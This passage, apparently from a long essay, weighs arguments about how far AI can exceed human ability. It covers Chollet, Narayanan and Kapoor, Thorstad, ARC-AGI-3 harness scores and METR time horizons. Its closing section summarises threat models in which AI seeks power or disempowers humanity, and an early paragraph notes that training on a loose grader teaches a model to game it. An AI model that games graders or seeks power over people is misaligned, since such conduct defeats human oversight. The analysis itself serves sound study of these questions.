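In such fields, AI can still imitate people and combine their judgements, but neither method can correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and a majority vote among them would have recommended it. People discovered the mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A machine could learn the same way, though physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

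The evidence from these fields is much thinner than from mathematics. In medicine, the automatic grader in *LiveMedBench* agreed only loosely with physicians, so training a model on its scores would partly teach the model to get high scores from the grader rather than to give better answers. Skills learned on checkable problems might carry over to problems that are hard to check, since language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But nearly all of those benchmarks have agreed answers, so they don't show how far the skills carry over to questions without them.

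## How much room there is above human ability in the real world

Results in games and formal proofs can be checked quickly, but most work also depends on equipment, colleagues and time. Some critics argue that limits on these slow progress more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, a machine far more intelligent than humans might achieve only a little more than they do.

### Chollet's argument from the environment

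François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, a culture and other people. He concluded that improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a whole factory produce more. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in his reply for MIRI.

François Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, because it is built for hands that grab and eyes that move with a head. He says that children who grow up in the wild never properly learn language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a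 clever person does, because people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its great problems.

Yudkowsky replies that humans function on the Moon. He also argues that Chollet has shown only that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, and that it may not need much. An AI might take three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky asks why that would matter.

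He also thinks clever people are weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than anyone else's or 10,000 times faster. If the cleverest human's limits showed the limits of intelligence, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would show that nobody could reach the Moon. A large group also doesn't always outdo one better mind. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who worked out their moves together online, led by four chess masters.

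Yudkowsky is right about clever people, but Chollet's point about culture is stronger, since nobody raised alone in a jungle would invent calculus. That point is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

On the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title. He accepts that intelligence alone seldom brings influence, and mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who had little success as an adult. But he thinks that simulating average people in larger numbers and at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery. He also thinks science has been speeding up for a long time because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when quantum physics helped people build better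 computers.

### A ball that can only get rounder

Chollet later argued that intelligence itself has a limit and that humans are close to it. His argument depends on the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, but one needs a thousand practice games and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

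*Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Alex Towell, quotes and criticises a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. He says machines will be faster than us and have better memories, but he counts these as advantages separate from intelligence, which people can mostly get from external tools.

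Learning efficiency can have a ceiling. If a person needs ten examples to grasp a new idea and the best possible learner needs eight, no machine could learn it from four. But performance also depends on how much experience a learner gets. AlphaGo Zero learned very inefficiently, needing far more games than any professional plays, but it could play them in days. Even if humans learned as efficiently as possible by Chollet's definition, machines could outperform us by learning from more experience.

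Towell objects that a notebook can't replace a larger working memory. People can consider only about seven things at once. You can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but you can still only work out how a few of them interact at a time. The shape of a protein depends on many interactions at once, and for decades researchers with supercomputers couldn't reliably predict it, until AlphaFold did.

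Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool. But AlphaFold does the part of the thinking that people couldn't do, and if a general AI did this for nearly everything, calling it a tool wouldn't make humans its equal.

Towell's best evidence for Chollet's view is ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. Towell says people solve about 85% of them and AI systems score significantly lower, but AI has since passed 85% on the original version. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5%. However, the model had trained on vastly more material than any person sees, which counts against it under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Neither score shows how close humans are to the best possible learner, which Towell takes to be Solomonoff induction.

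David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks the related question of whether a superintelligence would do things we could never understand, and thinks the answer may depend on the domain. An expert can follow AlphaZero's chess games because, although its play is superhuman, it is still playing chess. This limits how strange a machine could be in such a domain, but understanding AlphaZero's moves afterwards hasn't enabled anyone to beat it.

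### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. On this view, AI is more technology for people to use, so we should compare AI systems with people who have AI tools.

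Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where human limitations let a machine pull far ahead. They think that in many other tasks, much of the error is unavoidable and trained people already come close to the best possible performance. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

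Few critics of superintelligence have made claims that experiments could so easily prove wrong.

### Persuasion against professionals

The best test of the claim about persuasion is the series of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). AI had already changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. But debaters are used to impressing judges, which may differ from persuading the public. So the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose job is to ask strangers to support causes. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

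The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points and the AI by about 12.8, nearly twice as much. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.9-point difference was 4.3 to 7.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. In a further experiment that measured donations of real money, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers.

These results have limits. The conversations were in writing, which may have handicapped the canvassers, who normally rely on their voices and faces as well. The sample was also small, with nineteen people from one firm. And the people being persuaded had already agreed to talk, whereas a canvasser in the street first has to get someone to stop.

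Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the experiments didn't test their exact prediction. Giving to charity costs money, but it isn't against a donor's interests in the way that sending her savings to a fraudster would be. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but the results still undermine the reason for it. An AI nearly doubled the effect of experienced professionals, so they can't have been close to the limit of what conversation can do, at least in writing.

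An AI can also hold far more conversations than a person can. A million conversations would take 100 of these canvassers their entire careers so far, while a company with enough computing power could run them all in an afternoon. So an AI could be more influential than human persuaders even if each of its conversations were no better than theirs.

### Forecasting and unavoidable error

One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about both persuasion and forecasting have proved wrong or soon will. The evidence on forecasting is less clear.

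Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores from its benchmark, ForecastBench. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

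Those scores are too old to show how today's models compare. Even if AI matched humans at forecasting, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't clearly outperform them. A fair test would also compare AI with teams of trained people, since teams usually forecast better than individuals.

The scores also show why pulling ahead might be hard. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening, and nothing anybody could learn beforehand would change that. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of

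0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21

and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. A perfect forecaster thus beats one who is ten points off by only 0.01. If most questions about elections and wars were like this, superintelligence would bring only a small improvement.

But an event seldom has a single fixed probability. A coup may look 70% likely to someone who reads the newspapers and 95% likely to someone who has also noticed which generals have moved their families abroad. If 95% is right, the second forecaster can expect a score of about 0.05, far below 0.21. The amount of unavoidable error therefore depends on what the forecaster can find out and put together. Chaos limits some forecasts, such as the weather a month ahead, but nobody knows where the limit is for most political questions, or how close the best people are to it.

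### What faster thinking buys

A machine that thought much better than we do might still have to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set.

Imagine a research project that takes 100 weeks. Experiments that nobody can hurry take 30 of them, and thinking, planning and writing take the other 70. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still last 30 weeks, so it would go at most 100/30 ≈ 3.3 times faster. In general, if a share e of the time goes on such experiments and everything else speeds up s times, the project goes

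1 / (e + (1 − e) / s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law.

A better thinker can also choose better experiments. If it needed half as many, they would take 15 weeks, and the limit would rise to 100/15 ≈ 6.7.

| Speed of thinking | Same experiments | Half as many experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 times faster | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 times faster | 2.7 | 4.5 |
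| 100 times faster | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, further speed helps little, and needing fewer experiments matters much more. So the argument applies more to speed of thought than to good judgement. How many experiments good judgement could avoid depends on the field. In drug development, where most candidates fail in human trials, it might avoid well over half. A laboratory with more money could also run experiments side by side, though this wouldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

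Yudkowsky guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains 1,000 times, while letting them use only ordinary computers, would make progress about 50 times faster. By the formula, that is possible only if less than 2% of the work can't be sped up, far below the 30% in the example. He expects such researchers to get around the delays by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. That is plausible for AI research, where many experiments are computer programs, but less so for biology. Nobody has measured the actual speedup.

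The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Los Alamos, where famous physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of nearly $2 billion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Doing the physics instantly and for free would therefore have saved little money. But a share of the budget doesn't measure importance, since a country without physicists couldn't have built the bomb at any price. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that the laboratory and the plants were both necessary.

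### Thorstad on rapid self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five arguments that we have no good reason to expect it to then become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent in a short time.

1. **The claim is extraordinary.** In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need correspondingly strong evidence, since rapid growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model of world population predicted that it would be infinite by 2026.
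2. **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. **One bottleneck is enough.** If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
4. **Physics and resources set limits.** The transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
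5. **Performance grows more slowly than computing.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady, linear gains.

Supporters of an intelligence explosion have an answer to the last point. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. When a rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure. Which measure matters depends on the question, though. A slightly better weather forecast is of little use to a shopkeeper deciding whether to bring an umbrella, however we measure the improvement.

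His second reason is strong evidence about drugs, but his example from computing may favour the other side. Chip designers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort required rose eighteenfold. That period had about 21 doublings, so each one needed about 14% more research than the last. If AI systems running on those chips did the research, doubling a chip's computing power could roughly double the number of researchers it could run. That is far more than the 14% increase needed, so the growing difficulty of finding new ideas wouldn't by itself stop AI systems from continuing to improve the chips they run on.

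Factories might stop it, however, because a chip plant takes time to build no matter how many researchers there are. Thorstad also reports that most forecasters expect the doubling to end this decade or think it already has. Yudkowsky's general answer is that clever agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing exponentially when resources such as wheat ran short. That is good evidence that people get around bottlenecks over centuries, but Thorstad is disputing growth over months or years.

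Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a more intelligent designer builds proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies, more convincingly, that this is one case from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

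His case is therefore strong against an explosion within months, but it doesn't rule out slower growth. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, which he says is too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. He doubts that even this pace would last. But 20 years would be fast enough to worry anyone concerned about how intelligent AI eventually becomes. Yudkowsky argues that growth can have limits and still be dangerous, just as a supernova is deadly without being infinitely hot.

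### Low ceilings and slow results

Chollet uses the ball analogy to argue that intelligence has a low ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about forecasting and persuasion. Chollet's environmental bottleneck and the 30 weeks of experiments are used to argue that ability turns into results slowly. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the other.

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. But the hiring doesn't show that AI reads scans worse than people do, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and cheaper scans may lead to more scanning.

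In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow spread of those products. He says there is a big gap between models and products. According to a summary of the pair's later clarification, *a guide to understanding ai as normal technology*, they think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives governments and companies several chances to intervene. Even the critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

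The two kinds of limit can look the same at first, so early results may not show whether a tool is weak or is strong but spreading slowly. Suppose one tool halves the number of tumours that doctors miss, but only another 5% of the country's hospitals, all the same size, adopt it each year. A second tool reaches every hospital at once but cuts missed tumours by only 2.5%. After a year, both have cut the national total by 2.5%. After ten years, the first has cut it by 25%, while the second has still cut it by only 2.5%.

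How quickly a strong tool spreads depends on who has to approve it. A hospital needs regulators, insurers and doctors to accept a new system, but an AI company can use its own model as soon as it works. Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, according to the Korea Times. Slow adoption is therefore least likely to hold AI back in AI research.

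## How current AI systems compare with people

Giving people and AI systems the same task is a better test of AI's abilities than counting radiologists, which doesn't show how well AI reads scans. In 2026 the newest AI systems overtook ordinary people at learning unfamiliar games, and they could often finish programming jobs that take a person many hours. They still did poorly at research when nobody had told them what a good answer looked like.

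Models change faster than researchers can test them. At the end of November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of users' votes, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the leaders. Most careful comparisons with people used models several months older.

### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle tests that Chollet started, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out by trial and error what each move does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers had said they wanted the test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

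*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats intelligence as efficiency, measured by how many moves a player needs to solve a game on first meeting it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, explains that later levels carry more weight and that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic. If the baseline is 20 moves and a model takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or a quarter, of the credit for that level.

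The best model scored about 0.5% that spring. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of software around it and 99.9% with another. With the second set, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level.

This bears on Chollet's claim that human intelligence is already close to the best possible. If the median person needs about twice as many moves as a machine, ordinary people are not near the limit on these games, though the best players may be much closer. However, as with ARC's earlier puzzles, vast training counts against Astra under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

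### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers from one turn to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

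| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning switched off in the adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product and 30.16% without it, though this is a company's claim about its own product.

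On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

The higher figure seems fairer to me for comparison with people, because a person remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and the standard harness prevents the model from doing so. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

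People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike much of the real world, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### How long a task AI can finish

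METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates both from more than a hundred software tasks.

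A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on METR, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction to METR's method in March lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. The two February figures are enough to recover the curve:

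odds of success ≈ (14.5 / t)^0.53

Here t is the task length in hours. The curve gives Opus 4.6 an 86% chance of completing a half-hour task, 58% for an eight-hour task and 37% for a forty-hour one. So it would still fail about one half-hour task in seven, even though its horizon is over fourteen hours.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer who can test the result in a minute may accept a 50% chance of saving a day, but a pharmacist can't accept the same chance that a prescription is right.

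Small error rates add up in jobs with many steps. Some tests of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software such as a browser, give credit only if the model completes the whole job. Suppose a job has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. It will finish about 55% of such jobs (0.98³⁰), but a test that gave credit for each step would score it at 98%. Full completion is the better measure when one mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong day, ruins the whole job. OpenAI describes Astra as the world's best computer-use model, but that claim compares it with other models, not with people.

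METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task suite it was using has too few long tasks. In November 2026, it released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

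However, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption of a steady curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

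### The same question inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents succeed at whatever work its researchers give them, for which the instructions may be vague. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

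Agents' success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Ramez Naam, who earlier used complexity theory to argue against an intelligence explosion, thinks such data discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in that particular code might be up to ten times faster. Removing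 a factor of ten still leaves the estimates three or four times too long.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is compatible with the doubling in OpenAI's figures, because agents improved quickly at finishing long tasks some of the time but slowly at finishing short tasks nearly all of the time. A company that wants to replace a worker needs agents that rarely fail, but one that wants faster research can benefit from agents that sometimes finish long tasks, since its staff can discard the failures.

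These figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI made the estimates about its own products, and its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare outside look at one of these companies. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and seldom makes fully independent contributions. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times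 faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

### Research projects that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no fixed measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, additional computing for experiments and the open web. It couldn't look up the papers' findings because they were not yet public. Each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

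The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors', then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

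Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The standard was also high, since the original authors had worked for months and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The experiment therefore shows that agents fall short of expert researchers, not people in general. Still, the agents stopped with time and money to spare, so they probably would not have succeeded with a longer deadline alone.

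In its November update, METR found a similar weakness in newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even for code, automatic tests can pass work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions.

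Benchmarks make it easy to repeat a comparison under the same conditions, but mostly for tasks that a program can mark. Experts can judge work that nobody knows how to mark automatically, but their samples are small and their verdicts are open to dispute. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Where the two kinds of evidence conflict, as they do for coding and AI research, expert reviews and company records are the better guide to whether AI can do a whole job. Benchmarks are better for tracking how quickly a particular ability improves.

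### Scoring separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored a little over 25%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored somewhat more than 50%. The models were strong in knowledge and very weak at storing new memories.

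Weighting all abilities equally can hide a weakness in one of them. A system that forgets everything between sessions loses only 10 points out of 100. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Reynolds says that many current models have this weakness and use long inputs or outside databases to imitate a lasting memory.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise weak spots more heavily. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the average is

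AGI_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak abilities more influence. Suppose a system scores 80 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. Its average is 73 with p = 1, but falls to about 65 as p approaches 0 and to 47 when p is −1. As with the weights, no value of p is the correct one.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems and samples of people on the same ten mental faculties, then reporting where each system ranks among the people on each faculty. Unlike a total score, this would show whether a system beats the median person on every faculty or only on most. But the paper's example profiles are of hypothetical systems. The best-known measured profile is still that of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and it is a poor guide to the weaknesses of GPT-6 Astra.

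### Whether AI has already reached the human level

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They held that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human is perfect or has mastered every field. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 had not reached human-level general intelligence, because its standard requires matching a well-educated adult across the full range of abilities, and the systems' abilities were very uneven.

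The disagreement is mostly about what standard to use for general intelligence. A person who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury is still intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues, but nobody would put that person in charge of a project lasting several months, which supports the critics. Most arguments about AI replacing or overpowering people concern what machines can do, so for those arguments a system's particular strengths and weaknesses matter more than whether it counts as generally intelligent.

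### Weak spots from one generation to the next

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI on ARC-AGI-3 even after AI learned to solve the games, because it thought a machine would need much more exploration. People kept that lead for about six months. AI has also improved quickly on other tests that a program can grade. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, the error rate of its mid-tier model fell from 53.6% to 16.7% in one generation.

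Current models have weak memory, but the software around them, called a harness, can partly make up for it. Astra does much better when a harness preserves its reasoning, but a harness that helps a model through a game doesn't necessarily help it learn a job over several months.

Physical work is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The report gives no success rate for human workers, and one failure in 25 may be too many for a factory.

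Poor judgement in open-ended research has lasted longer than the other weaknesses, appearing in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments and again in METR's November update. Developers can't easily train it away, because no program can score a model's choice of research question. But the two studies are only a few months apart, and ARC Prize's mistaken forecast is a reason to be cautious about predicting how long any weakness will last.

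## Which objections threaten which risk arguments

A weakness in AI, such as poor memory or poor research judgement, makes it safer only if the danger depends on the missing ability. People give at least four arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and these depend on very different abilities, so an objection that defeats one argument may not affect the others.

### What each argument needs

Richard Ngo's second-species argument assumes the most about AI's abilities. Its first premise is about AIs that could outdo all of humanity working together, at unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones. Its fourth premise is that such AIs would gain control of the future if their goals conflicted with ours. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says that whether they gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well we can see what the systems are doing, how tightly we constrain them, and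 how well governments and companies cooperate.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that surpasses humans at designing AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine "could design even better machines", and an explosion would unquestionably follow. The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good didn't mean the argument mainly as a warning, though he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

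Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument requires AI that "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion. He says this doesn't require AGI or superintelligence, and that the "system" may be many smaller systems working together. The AI must also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would bring. He argues that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some will seek power, and that this could permanently disempower humans. He first estimated the chance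 of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% a year later.

The fourth argument, which has no standard statement, is that many specialized systems, none of them very general, could together push people out of important decisions. Drexler's collection of AI services comes closest to describing such a world, though he thinks people could control it more easily than a single agent. For the argument to work, each important job must have a system that does it better or more cheaply than people. Carlsmith mentions a threshold that would be more than enough, a level of automation at which "unaided machines can perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers". He likes its precision but doesn't think his own argument requires it.

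### Taking out the word "intelligence"

We can test whether an objection matters to one of these arguments by replacing the word "intelligence" in the argument with a list of abilities that give power, then checking whether the objection still denies a premise. Ngo's first premise becomes the claim that people will build AIs far better than humanity at research, engineering, persuasion, planning and hacking, even in situations new to the AIs. Good's becomes the claim that people will build an AI that designs AI better than they do.

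Carlsmith says in a footnote that by "more intelligent" he means only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and that readers who dislike the word can substitute the list. He agrees that these abilities have many dimensions, but says that the quality of a house does too, and that a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

Persuasion is itself a bundle of different skills, so a critic could object that the list brings the problem back. But we can measure persuasion by its results, such as how much money people give after a conversation. The restatement also leaves out Ngo's clause about new situations. His version needs that clause because a machine could excel at all five abilities in familiar settings and still fail when something unexpected happened.

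Each cell in the table assumes that the objection in its row is sound, and gives its effect on the restated argument.

| Objection | Ngo's second species | Good's explosion | Carlsmith's power-seeking AI | Many specialized systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions | No threat: a list of abilities replaces it | Weakens: skill at AI design may grow alone | No threat: he already lists tasks | No threat: each system does one job |
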